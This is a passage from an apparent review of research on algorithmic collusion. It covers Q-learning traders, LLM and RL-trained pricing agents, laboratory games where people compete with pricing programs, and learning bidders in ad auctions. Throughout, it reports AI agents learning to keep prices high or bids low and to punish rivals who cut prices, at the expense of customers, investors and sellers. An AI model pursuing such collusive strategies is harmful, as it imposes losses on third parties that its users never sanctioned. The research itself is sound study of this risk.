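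Sometimes both programs happen to trade cautiously, and the price moves only modestly. At first they respond with large orders, which take them straight back to the unprofitable situation. Each time, the estimate for a large order after a modest move falls a little, while the estimate for a small order hardly changes because the programs rarely place one. Eventually the small order has the higher estimate, and both programs switch to it. It pays well, so its estimate rises further. After a large price move, though, the large order still has the highest estimate.

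The result works like Gita's threat, although neither program has any representation of a rival. Each has learned only that large orders lead to situations where it earns less. "Punishment" describes the effect of the aggressive trading and implies no motive.

To test whether the threat was real, Dou and colleagues waited until the programs had finished learning, then added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual order had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about the same burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after that. This matches the theory of price triggers, which predicts that once a disturbance crosses a threshold, its size does not affect the size of the response.

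The researchers also made one program trade too much for a single period. It earned more, at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Finally, the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, so they could no longer react to it, and the profit index fell to zero. This test is the most convincing because it took away the programs' means of detecting overtrading and left the rest of the market unchanged.

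In this market the index was about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than they would have under competition. That is close to the limit for two traders, since even a perfect cartel of Finn and Gita earns only 12.5% more than they do when they compete.

Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers cannot work if noise is high, or if information-insensitive investors have little weight in the market. Without these investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the combined order, so informed traders have to keep their orders small relative to the noise to avoid revealing what they know. The price then mostly reflects noise, and traders can learn little from it about whether anyone has stopped colluding.

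### Bad luck in noisy markets

The programs also hold back in markets where price triggers cannot work. In the Finn and Gita example, suppose noise traders either buy 10 shares or sell 10, with equal odds, and Gita buys 3.

| Finn buys | Profit if noise traders buy | Profit if noise traders sell | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 shares | −$12.00 | $48.00 | $18.00 |
| 4.5 shares | −$24.75 | $65.25 | $20.25 |

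The larger order earns more on average, but its results vary more. A Q-learning program that stops placing the larger order after a run of bad luck may never correct its low estimate. After a run of good luck, the program keeps placing the order, and ordinary results soon bring the estimate back down to the correct value. Lasting underestimates are therefore more common for large orders than for small ones.

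Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, because the programs discard good strategies too early. They label it "artificial stupidity" and the price triggers "artificial intelligence". If only one program wrongly avoids large orders, its rival benefits, but if both avoid them, both earn more than they would under competition.

When the researchers made one program trade too much in a noisy market, it again gained at the other's expense, but both returned to their usual orders in the next period without any punishment. Patience also affects the two kinds of restraint differently. As the researchers raised the programs' discount factor from 0.05 to 0.95, the profit index rose in the quiet market but barely changed in the noisy one. That makes sense, because a threat of future losses matters only to a program that gives weight to the future.

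### Who bears the loss

The informed programs earn about the same in quiet and noisy markets, but their profits come from different people. The table gives average profits per period in three of the simulated markets. The market maker roughly breaks even in all three.

| Noise (standard deviation of the noise order) | Each informed program | Information-insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
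| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

In the quiet market, hedging funds and small investors who follow charts bear all the losses. When noise is extreme, both groups end up trading on the same side as the programs and make a little money, while noise traders lose heavily.

Most of these losses would occur without collusion, because informed traders profit from their information even when they compete. If collusion adds about 10% to profits in the quiet market, it accounts for about 5 of each program's profit of 54.

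Collusion also makes prices less informative. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by how much the informed traders' combined order varies relative to the noise. Finn and Gita's cartel cuts their combined order from 8 shares to 6. The measure depends on the square of the order, so informativeness falls by 44%. At 7 shares, where the profit index is 0.75, it falls by 23%. Other traders may therefore lose more from worse prices than the programs' modest extra profit suggests. In the simulations, collusion also reduced liquidity and left prices further from fundamental value.

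In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) point out a paradox in collusion that relies on price triggers. The programs need informative prices to detect a defector, but their collusion makes prices less informative. Prices can never be perfectly informative in a market where programs collude this way.

Liquidity and price informativeness improved relative to a perfect cartel as the number of informed programs increased from two to nine. The profit index fell in the quiet market once there were more than four programs. The paper reports that the index rose in the noisy market, although its own theory predicts a fall.

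### Is it collusion if nobody agreed to it?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves say that their programs have no agreement, communication or intent. The researchers instead define collusion by behaviour, saying that traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and if each could gain for a while by trading more, at the others' expense.

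Brown is right about ordinary usage, and antitrust law has mostly followed it. But the people who sell to Finn and Gita lose $2 a share whether or not the two ever spoke. It matters more whether rivals would punish a program that started competing. If they would, hiding the information that reveals a defection might end the collusion. If the programs have merely learned badly, hiding information would do nothing, and better learning would restore competition.

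Tran and Yu count a market as collusive only if punishment makes cheating unprofitable. To test this, they copy a running market, make one program cheat for a single period in the copy, and compare what its rival does in the two versions. Both versions use the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's behaviour comes from the cheating.

Q-learning programs that set product prices passed this test for collusion. When one cut its price, the other responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the cheating lost money. Programs that traded on private information failed it. Their order sizes had moved 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but when one program cheated, its rival never reacted, and the cheater gained 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. Programs that maximized only immediate profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, restrained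 their orders even more. Tran and Yu attribute the restraint to over-pruning.

This result agrees with Dou and colleagues more than it first appears to. Tran and Yu's trading market has no information-insensitive investors, so the theory rules out price triggers there. With less noise, the rival did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. Their study therefore confirms the learning error but doesn't change the evidence for price triggers.

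High prices can also result from how programs are matched with rivals. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) studied programs that set product prices using Q-learning tables. They randomly assigned some programs to keep the same rival throughout and others to change rivals repeatedly. Keeping the same rival raised the profit index by 0.27, averaged over training, and the effect was positive in all 20 pairs of runs.

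In half of the runs, the programs could not see their rival's price, so they could not detect or punish a price cut. Keeping the same rival still raised profits. By the end of training, the difference in these runs was 0.52, while in runs with visible prices it had shrunk until it was indistinguishable from zero. Arslan and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

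The researchers suggest that two programs that always meet each other learn from the same sequence of events. When one tries a high price, the other earns more from whatever it is doing, and both programs' estimates can rise together. The researchers tested predictions from this explanation, and only about half held. This effect may also matter less on a large exchange, where a program meets many others, than in a contract that two or three specialists trade all day.

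Their experiment also shows that self-interest can easily be mistaken for punishment. A shop whose rival cuts prices has a reason to cut its own, even if it cares only about today's sales. When programs could see their rival's price cut, this response accounted for a third to a half of what a simple test would count as punishment.

### Do language models punish defectors?

LLM agents could in principle collude more easily than Q-learning programs, because they can reason about a rival and start with information about cartels. Tran and Yu cite a study of LLM agents in double auctions by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) as evidence that such agents can coordinate. But they caution that most studies of LLM collusion measure how close prices or profits come to a cartel's, which cannot show whether the agents would punish a defector.

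Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in an earlier study of LLM agents that set prices, and found that each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu reproduced this pattern with a model told to maximise only its current profit. Such a model has no reason to punish a rival, so the pattern is weak evidence of a threat.

Tran and Yu gave each model in their own trading market a plain description of the rules, the results of up to 30 past periods and its own notes. They told it to maximise total profit and did not mention competition or collusion. The models earned no more than competitive traders would have, and often less. None of the 24 tests in which the models could see one another's orders showed a significant response to cheating.

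Some of these agents still looked like a cartel. The table shows the orders that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, placed in markets with different amounts of noise. More noise makes it easier to hide an order, so a trader should place larger orders. The index here measures order size, where 0 again means competition and 1 means a cartel.

| Noise relative to variation in the asset's value | Competitive order per $1 of value | Cartel order per $1 of value | Qwen3-8B's order per $1 of value | Index |
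|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.80 | −5.10 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.91 | −1.16 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.37 |

The model hardly changed its orders as the market changed, so it appeared to compete recklessly when there was little noise and to trade with extreme restraint when there was a lot. A researcher who tested only the noisiest market might have reported a cartel. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, adjusted its orders properly and traded at almost exactly the competitive level in both thin and deep markets.

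The models' written output was a poor guide to their behavior. When Tran and Yu let Qwen3-8B traders exchange messages, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened another and none responded to cheating. In the pricing game, several open models wrote about price wars but never started one. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and matched a 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

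Training can teach a model, as a side effect, to punish a rival's price cuts. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, in the pricing game. Against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed markup to its cost and ignore its rival. Against a rival that always copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high. Against a rival that often undercut it, it learned to match the cuts.

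The researchers then paired trained models with copies of themselves. Models from the second and third kinds of training earned 1.50 and 1.49 times the competitive profit, respectively, at nearly identical prices. But when the researchers made one copy cut its price by 10%, the models that had trained against a price-copying rival did not react, so the cut was profitable. The models that had trained against an undercutting rival matched the cut, so it lost money. They had learned to enforce high prices, although their training rewarded them only for coping with a rival that undercut them.

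Collusion could plausibly arise by accident this way. Two competing firms might buy the same agent, which its developer had trained to do well against aggressive rivals, and find that neither can profitably cut prices. But the effect was fragile. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and small price cuts were still profitable. The trained models were also very small by current standards, with at most four billion parameters. Tran and Yu did not test agents that use outside tools or leading models from developers other than OpenAI.

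### How much depends on the settings

A Q-learning program's behaviour depends heavily on its learning rate. In the noisy market, Dou and colleagues found a profit index of 0.8 to 0.9 at the highest learning rate they tried and 0.1 to 0.2 at the lowest. A program with a low learning rate averages over more results, so a run of bad luck misleads it less. In the quiet market, the index ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how well the learning rate matched the speed at which exploration faded. The researchers call these profits robustly high, but 0.2 seems too low for that description.

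Another difficulty is that the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize. At one decision a second, even 20 million periods would take more than three years of normal stock-market hours. A firm could train its program in a simulator beforehand, but it would have to guess how its rivals' programs behave.

Newer methods can learn to collude much faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a newer kind of reinforcement learning that can choose any price instead of picking from a list. Pairs of these programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at one decision a second. In 36% of the simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. But these programs sold products to customers whose demand followed a fixed formula, with no noise that could hide a price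 cut, so the result may not carry over to trading.

More advanced learning does not reliably lead to collusion. Tran and Yu cite a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues in which pricing programs based on deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network, settled closer to competitive prices. However, *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes a study by Cont and Xiong, also from 2024, in which market makers that learn in a similar way kept their spreads above the competitive level.

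How alike the programs are also matters. In most of their simulations, Dou and colleagues gave every informed program the same learning rule and settings. When they let two programs differ in learning rate by a factor of up to 100, each still had an index between 0.3 and 0.8 in the quiet market. This is some evidence that the result is robust, but the programs still had the same kind of table, the same information and the same goal, and real firms' programs would differ in all three. Tran and Yu cite work by Keppo and colleagues (2026) in which LLM agents colluded less when they differed from one another.

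Dou and colleagues argue that firms might not correct the error their programs share, even though a program that learned more accurately had a lot to gain from a cruder rival in the noisy market. An upgrade by one firm would push the others to follow, and all would end up with lower profits. When the researchers let the programs choose their own learning rates, the programs tended to settle on crude learning. The argument is weaker for firms than for Q-learning programs, because a firm that can profit from better software this year has little reason to wait, and it may not know that its rivals are making the same mistake.

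Firms that buy from the same supplier could end up with similar programs without trying. Aldridge adds that markets cope well with naive traders partly because their mistakes are independent and cancel out. Agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake at once.

There is little evidence from outside simulations. Dou and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which Assad and colleagues linked pricing algorithms to higher prices. But petrol stations display their prices publicly, while a trader can usually infer a rival's actions only from the market price.

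## Does algorithmic collusion survive when people take part?

Programs that collude reliably with one another often stop doing so once people compete with them or can overrule them. In the most detailed experiment so far, markets where people had access to a collusive program had lower prices than markets where nobody had one. In other experiments, a single program raised prices, so the outcome depends on the program's strategy, the number of sellers and who decides when to use it.

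The best controlled evidence comes from price-setting games. Every seller names a price, the cheapest seller gets the customers, and everyone then sees what the others charged. The game mirrors a first-price auction in which all bidders value the item equally. A seller with no costs who wins the sale by charging 3 when customers would pay 4 gives up 1 and keeps 3. An advertiser who wins a slot worth 4 with a bid of 1 also gives up 1 and keeps 3. Findings about sellers who keep prices high should therefore carry over fairly well to bidders who keep bids low.

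These results carry over less well to trading, where rivals' actions are harder to see. A person can compete away the extra profit that informed traders make by colluding only if that person has the same information, and a day trader without it just adds noise. People took part in these games as the programs' rivals and users, but the customers who paid the collusive price were simulated.

### A program that punishes for one round

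Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 people play a pricing game in pairs. Each seller chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers each bought one unit from the cheaper seller if the price was no more than 4, and sellers who charged the same price split the customers equally. The sellers had no costs. After every round there was a 95% chance of another. Participants played five games and were randomly re-paired after each.

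Some participants could use a Q-learning program that had learned its strategy in simulations against other Q-learning programs and did not learn further during the experiment. The program charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the last round or if both charged 1. Otherwise it charges 1. If a person undercuts it once and then accepts the punishment by charging 1 in the next round, the program also charges 1 in that round and then returns to 4.

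| Round | Program's price | Person's price | Program earns | Person earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 180 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |

Undercutting gains the person 60 in round 2 and costs them 90 in round 3. With a discount factor of δ, colluding is at least as good if

120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ, or δ ≥ 2/3

The 95% chance of another round acts as a discount factor of 0.95, so colluding earned clearly more over the two rounds, 234 against 208.5. In a two-seller market, no strategy earns more against this program than charging 4 every time.

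### Access to the program lowered prices

Normann and colleagues put 100 people in each of three groups. People in the baseline group set all their own prices. In the outsourcing group, they could hand their pricing to the program at the start of each game, but could not take it back until the game ended. In the recommendation group, they could ask the program for advice at the start of each game, then follow or override its suggested price in every round.

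To give the program a good chance of succeeding, the researchers had everyone play practice games against it. They also showed people in the outsourcing and recommendation groups its average profits from an earlier experiment. When both sellers used the program in that experiment, they earned about 2,120 each, compared with 1,313 each when neither did. When only one seller used it, that seller earned 1,190 and the rival earned 1,577.

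| Group | Used the program, first game | Used the program, last game | Average price, first game | Average price, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Outsourcing | 70% | 47% | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendation | 86% | 77% | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Across all five games, between 45% and 86% of the people who could use the program did so, and the rates were higher when they could override it. Outsourcing to the program raised prices at first. But prices in the outsourcing group then fell, while people in the baseline group learned to collude without help. By the last game, the baseline group had the highest prices.

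The evidence for this reversal is stronger for recommendations than for outsourcing. Participants met only others in their own set of ten, so each group provides just ten independent observations. In the main regression, final prices in both program groups were significantly below the baseline. In a simpler test comparing the sets' averages, the difference was clear for recommendations (p = 0.002) but not for outsourcing (p = 0.11).

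### Undercutting drove users away

Whenever both sellers in the outsourcing group used the program, the price was 4 in every round. Few markets had two programs, though. If 47% of people delegate and pairing is random, both sellers will delegate in only about 22% of markets. After the first game, about a quarter of markets had two programs, and around half had one program and one person.

The person in a mixed market could have earned 120 a round by charging 4 throughout, but only 27% did so. In 35% of the mixed markets, the person repeatedly undercut the program and then charged 1 to end the punishment. This cycle earns the person (180 + 30) ÷ 2 = 105 a round and the program's user (0 + 30) ÷ 2 = 15. In practice, users who faced it earned about 21 a round, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets.

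Delegating was still the better choice on average. Users who delegated earned 120 a round instead of 95 if their rival also delegated, and 57 instead of 50 if their rival didn't. But a user who delegated alone could see their rival earning 95, and in the first game 59% of these users did worse than the average person in a market without programs. This probably explains why many of them stopped delegating.

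Normann and colleagues think the undercutters wanted to beat their rivals, even at a cost to themselves, because they had been told how the program worked and had practised against it. This may be part of the explanation, but the researchers also cite an experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko in which people played against a program whose strategy they knew, and no other person lost money when a player stopped cooperating. Most players still did so too often. Some people may find an immediate payoff of 180 hard to resist.

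### Overriding prolonged the punishment

In the recommendation group, both sellers used the program in 62% to 72% of markets, yet the average price in these markets was only about 2.5. When the program suggested a price of 4, people followed the suggestion between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. Those who overrode it cut the price by 2.2 on average, which set off a punishment.

People also overrode the punishments. When the program suggested 1, they charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. This may have been an attempt to restore high prices, but it prolonged the punishment. If the program advises both sellers to charge 1, and one does but the other charges 3, their prices don't match, so the program advises both to charge 1 again. A punishment should last one round, but the average was 1.9 rounds, and 3.1 in markets where only one seller had the program. The longest lasted 39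 rounds. After the first punishment in a game ended, people ignored the advice to return to a price of 4 in 63% of cases.

Two sellers who took the program's advice earned 69 a round each, just over half as much as sellers who both delegated fully. People's control over the program therefore protected customers, although nobody used it for that purpose.

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Zalando, a large European online retailer, where algorithms price most products and managers can override them. A manager who oversees thousands of products probably overrides a much smaller share of prices than a student who approves every price, so the effect could be weaker there.

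### When researchers assign the program

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, used the same program and the same customers, but assigned the program to sellers instead of letting them choose it. The 313 participants played three games in markets with two or three sellers. The prices for markets with only programs come from simulations.

| Sellers in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
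| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one program | 1.32 |
| One person and two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with a program made no significant difference to the price. Replacing both brought the price almost to 4, but left no people in the market. Assad and colleagues found the same pattern among German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose only when both had adopted a pricing algorithm. Those firms had chosen their software, so letting people decide whether to adopt an algorithm does not always prevent harm.

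In markets with two people and one program, the program lowered the price, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). The program returns to a high price only after all three sellers have charged 1, or all three have charged 4, in the same round. The two people could not communicate and rarely moved to a high price together. In most of these markets they kept charging 1, so the price stayed low even in rounds when the program went back to 4.

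One person facing two programs can return to a high price without another person's help, and can also profit from undercutting. With three sellers, colluding at a price of 4 earns each 4 × 20 = 80 a round. Undercutting earns 180 in one round and 20 in the punishment round that follows, an average of 100. Werner estimates that only 29% of people used this strategy in the last game, while 48% always charged 4. The high average price in these markets is therefore partly due to people who could have earned more by undercutting.

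Werner also tested programs that punish undercutting for longer, which makes it unprofitable even with three sellers. When one person faced two of these programs, prices were lower than when one person faced two of the simpler ones, probably because people found the simple strategy easier to work out.

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found the clearest case of a program raising prices in a market with people. Their 309 participants played in markets of three sellers, each choosing between a high price and a low one. In some markets, a program set the price for one seller. It set the high price in the first round. After that, its chance of setting the high price equalled the share of its two human rivals who had chosen that price in the previous round, so if one of them had undercut, it still set the high price half the time.

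When participants did not know whether a program was present, sellers chose the high price in the last game 51% of the time with a program and 22% without one. When they did know, the figures were 38% and 28%, and the program had no significant effect. Telling people about the program did not significantly change prices either. People were poor at guessing whether a program was present, putting the chance at 46% on average when there was one and 58% when there wasn't, apparently because they associated cooperation with people.

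The seller with the program earned less than the two people in the same market, much like the lone users in the outsourcing group. A firm would therefore prefer its rivals to adopt such a program first, which could slow the spread of these programs.

*Competition Between Human and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Markets* (Schauer and Schnurr, 2022) reports preliminary results from a near-real-time laboratory market. People and reinforcement-learning programs colluded with one another, but less than people did with other people or programs did with other programs. Prices in mixed markets could therefore be above the competitive level but still lower than in markets without programs.

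### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict less than their summaries suggest. Programs paired with each other in the outsourcing group colluded as well as they had in Werner's simulations, but people's choices made such pairs uncommon. If nearly every seller had delegated and none could override the program, prices in the same experiment would probably have been close to 4.

The human prices used as a benchmark also rose as people gained experience. In Werner's study, pairs of people raised their average price from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the third. In Normann and colleagues' baseline group, the average reached 3.12 by the fifth game. Whether a program looks harmful can therefore depend on how much practice at colluding the people in the comparison have had. In Werner's three-seller markets, for example, programs alone charged more than people alone in the first two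 games, but there was no difference by the third.

One program among three sellers raised prices in Normann and Sternberg's study but not in Werner's because the programs used different strategies. Normann and Sternberg's program kept charging the high price when its two rivals chose different prices, while Werner's charged it only after all three sellers agreed. Sellers in Normann and Sternberg's study also had only two prices to choose from, which made agreement easier. The practice games probably matter less, because similar shares of people exploited a single program in Werner's study (29%), where nobody had practised against it, and in the outsourcing group (35%).

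All these experiments were short. Participants in Normann and colleagues' study played about 100 rounds in total, against up to five different rivals. In *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018), where sellers chose quantities instead of prices, people and a program began to collude only after about 400 rounds, compared with about 800 for pairs of people in another team's experiment. The program then earned 70.3 a round and the person 64.8. Patient sellers who compete with a program for years might learn to collude with it, even though the students in these experiments learned only to undercut it.

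### One independent seller in theory

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, ask how high prices can stay when one or more people set their own prices in a market of colluding agents. In their model, N sellers with no costs compete over many rounds, and the seller with the lowest price makes all the sales. Customers will pay at most 1, and competition would bring the price to about 0. The agents' strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no seller could gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategies. A person behaves as a no-regret learner, who in the long run does at least as well as any fixed price would have done.

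Suppose that all the agents charge 1 until someone undercuts, and then charge 0 forever. A person modelled as a no-regret learner soon undercuts, and the price collapses to 0. A milder threat keeps the price higher. With ten agents, each earns a tenth of the sales at a price of 1, or 0.1 a round. If the agents respond to undercutting by charging 0.1 instead of 0, an undercutter can take every sale at just below 0.1, but earns no more than by colluding. This threat still deters other agents from undercutting, and the price with a person in the market is about 0.1 instead of 0.

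The agents can keep the price higher by having one of them choose its punishment price at random while the rest go on charging 1. But there is a limit. Let c be what the person earns per round. A fixed price p makes a sale whenever every rival charges more than p, so the no-regret property implies that

p × (share of rounds in which every rival charges more than p) ≤ c

Rivals can therefore all charge more than p in at most a share c/p of rounds. Adding this up over all prices gives an average market price of at most c × (1 + ln(1/c)), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the person has replaced the least profitable agent, c is at most 1/N, because that agent earned no more than an equal share and switching could not improve on it. The ceiling is then

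(1 + ln N) ÷ N

| Sellers, including one person | Highest sustainable average price |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

One person makes little difference in a market of two but almost restores competition in a market of a hundred. The ceiling is less than twice as high if the person replaces any other agent in the less profitable half.

Replacing the most profitable agent with a person may not lower the price. Suppose that one agent charges slightly less than 1 and makes every sale, while the others charge 1 and threaten to charge 0 if any of them undercuts. A person who replaces the first agent has no reason to charge less, so the price stays near 1.

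Collina and colleagues can drop their assumptions about the agents when the market includes several independent people. If M people are no-regret learners, the average price is at most M ÷ e^(M−1), whatever the agents do and however many there are. This is because the people compete with one another, and the agents can't use threats to stop them. The bound is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five.

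### Which people does the theory describe?

The theory fits some of the people in the experiments much better than others. Someone who colludes patiently, for example, is not a no-regret learner. A person who charges 4 in every round against Werner's program, which also charges 4, earns 120 a round. A fixed price of 3 would have earned 180 against those same prices, so the person's regret stays at 60 a round. Undercutting would have set off punishments, but regret is calculated as if rivals' prices would have stayed the same.

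The person who alternates between 3 and 1 qualifies as the model's "human", because they earn 105 a round, while the best fixed price against the program's alternating 4 and 1 would have earned 90. The result that one person can break collusion therefore applies to people who undercut the program. Werner estimates that 61% of people who faced a single program always charged 4 in the last game. Always charging 4 against this program keeps the price at its maximum, above the ceiling of 0.85 that the theory gives for two sellers.

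The model also assumes identical products and customers who always buy from the cheapest seller. If customers were loyal or products differed, undercutting would win fewer sales, so an independent seller might do less to bring prices down.

The assumption that matters most for newer agents is that they cannot change their strategies when a person enters. Collina and colleagues show that if agents know who is pricing independently and can settle on a new equilibrium, the price can stay close to 1 with any number of agents. The agents can keep their own prices high and let the person undercut them slightly, because they no longer have to carry out threats designed to stop another agent from undercutting. The theorem shows only that such an equilibrium exists, not that agents would find it. The programs used by Werner and by Normann and colleagues had stopped learning before they competed with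 a person, so they could not have looked for a new equilibrium, but an LLM agent that reads the record of past prices might look for one.

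## How do learning bidders change prices in advertising auctions?

Learning programs can lower the price of advertising space well below what competing advertisers would be willing to pay, so the website or search engine that sells it earns less. Whether they lower the price depends on the payment rule and on what a program can learn from an auction it has lost. Researchers have mostly tested people and programs in separate auctions, so they largely have to infer how the programs affect an advertiser who still bids by hand.

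### How people bid

Search engines sell several ad slots at once, and higher slots attract more clicks. A generalised second-price (GSP) auction assigns the slots in order of bid, with the highest bidder at the top. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the one just below. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction ranks advertisers in the same way but charges each one the value of the clicks that its presence takes from those below. Under VCG rules, an advertiser can do no better than to bid the true value of a click, whereas a lower bid is often better under GSP rules.

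Noti, Nisan and Yaniv (2014) tested both formats on 120 people in *An experimental evaluation of bidders' behavior in ad auctions*. They ran 24 sessions, half under each format. In each session, five players competed for five slots in one auction per second for 25 minutes, and could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the player, and the slots drew clicks from 38%, 29%, 20%, 11% and 2% of visitors.

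If everyone in a GSP session bids their true value, the player with a value of 45 pays 39 coins a click for the top slot and earns 0.38 × (45 − 39) = 2.28 coins per auction. The same player would earn 0.20 × (45 − 27) = 3.60 coins by dropping to the third slot.

The players changed their bids more often as the session went on, even in VCG auctions where they knew exactly what a click was worth to them. On a scale where random assignment of slots scores 50% and the best assignment scores 100%, the groups still reached 80% to 90%. The seller earned at least as much as theory predicts, and GSP auctions tended to bring in more than VCG auctions.

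Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, calculated players' regret, or how far their earnings fell short of what the best fixed bid would have earned, over the second half of each session. Players with the highest value fell short by less than 6%, while those with the lowest value fell short by more than 50%. None of the 60 people in GSP auctions beat the best fixed bid by varying their bids. The low-value players bid too much, probably because rational bidding would have left them at the bottom of the page and they kept trying to win. The researchers assigned the values at random, so differences in ability or education cannot explain the gap.

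The percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a low-value player's profit is small to begin with. In a VCG auction where the others bid truthfully, a player with a value of 21 earns 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 coins in the free bottom slot. Moving up one slot brings in 0.11 × 21 = 2.31 coins but costs 27 × (0.11 − 0.02) = 2.43. Overbidding to move up one slot therefore turns a profit of 0.42 into a loss of 0.12. Small advertisers who bid by hand are in a similar position, so they should probably worry more about bidding too much than too little.

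### Low bids in first-price auctions

Learning programs can settle on low bids in first-price auctions and profit from it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each program kept one estimate of each bid's payoff and no record of earlier auctions. Across 1,000 simulations of 1,000,000 auctions each, the average price ended up at 0.95, the competitive level, in second-price auctions and at 0.24 in first-price auctions.

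The programs had no record of past bids, so they could not have learned to punish a rival, and this is not collusion in Tran and Yu's sense. Banchio and Skrzypacz trace this outcome to the way the programs recover from experiments. Suppose both bid 0.20. They tie, so each wins half the auctions and earns 0.40 on average. One of them then tries 0.25, wins every time and earns 0.75 in a first-price auction. The other earns nothing, so its estimate of what a bid of 0.20 earns falls until it starts trying other bids.

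In a second-price auction, if the loser bids 0.20, the winner pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95. The winner therefore has no incentive to lower its bid, and the loser may have to raise its own bid much further to match it. In a first-price auction, the winner earns most by bidding just one step above its rival, so the two bids tend to converge again at a low level such as 0.25.

A tie at 0.25 earns each program only 0.375. A program updates its estimate only for the bid it has placed, so its estimate for 0.20 stays the same after it stops bidding 0.20. When its estimate for 0.25 falls below its estimate for 0.20, the program returns to 0.20. The two programs therefore keep moving among several low bids and never stay at 0.95 for long.

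Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations for the low first-price bids. The bids stayed low even when the programs could experiment only one step up or down, which made a profitable higher bid easy to find. When both formats started at low bids, the second-price programs rose back to the competitive level if they explored enough, but the first-price programs did not. The low bids also persisted over 100 million auctions in which exploration never stopped. By contrast, the over-pruning that Dou and colleagues found among trading programs depends on exploration fading away.

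First-price bids rose almost to the competitive level when the seller revealed the lowest bid that would have won. With this information, a program can calculate what every possible bid would have earned and revise all its estimates at once. After both programs have moved to 0.25, each can calculate that 0.20 would have lost, so it has no reason to return to that bid. Google started giving buyers this information when it adopted first-price rules. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that it could have the opposite effect with programs that remember past bids, because they could detect when a rival had raised its bid.

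Bids were higher with three programs than with two, but often still below the competitive level. Making the programs give more weight to future rewards reversed much of the increase. A reserve price (a minimum bid) of 0.20 eliminated the lowest bids without raising the rest.

*Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions* (Rawat, 2023) tested how far the finding depends on such details by varying many of them at random. It ran three sets of simulations, each with 500 trials of up to 100,000 auctions. First-price auctions brought in less revenue than second-price auctions even when the item's value changed from round to round. The same was true with bandit algorithms, a simpler kind of learner that does not plan ahead. The shortfall was larger when there were fewer bidders and when programs updated their estimates only for the bid they had placed. High reserve prices could offset it.

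Evidence from a real advertising platform is less alarming for sellers. *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) compared bids for the same bidder, advertisement and position on the page before and after the platform switched from second-price to first-price rules. Bids fell, but by less than the competition justified, so these bidders were paying too much. The study captures an adjustment to new rules, though, and bids might keep falling as software gains experience.

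An advertiser who bids by hand could do well against two programs that keep bidding about 0.24 for a slot worth 1 by bidding 0.30, but the programs would probably respond. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a third bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1, the two programs mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, above the 0.50 that a perfect cartel of the two would have bid. They might react differently to a person who bids more predictably.

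### A loser with nothing to learn from

The ranking of the two formats reverses for no-regret learners. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studied pairs of bidders who value an item differently and use multiplicative weights, the weight-doubling design from the earlier first-price example.

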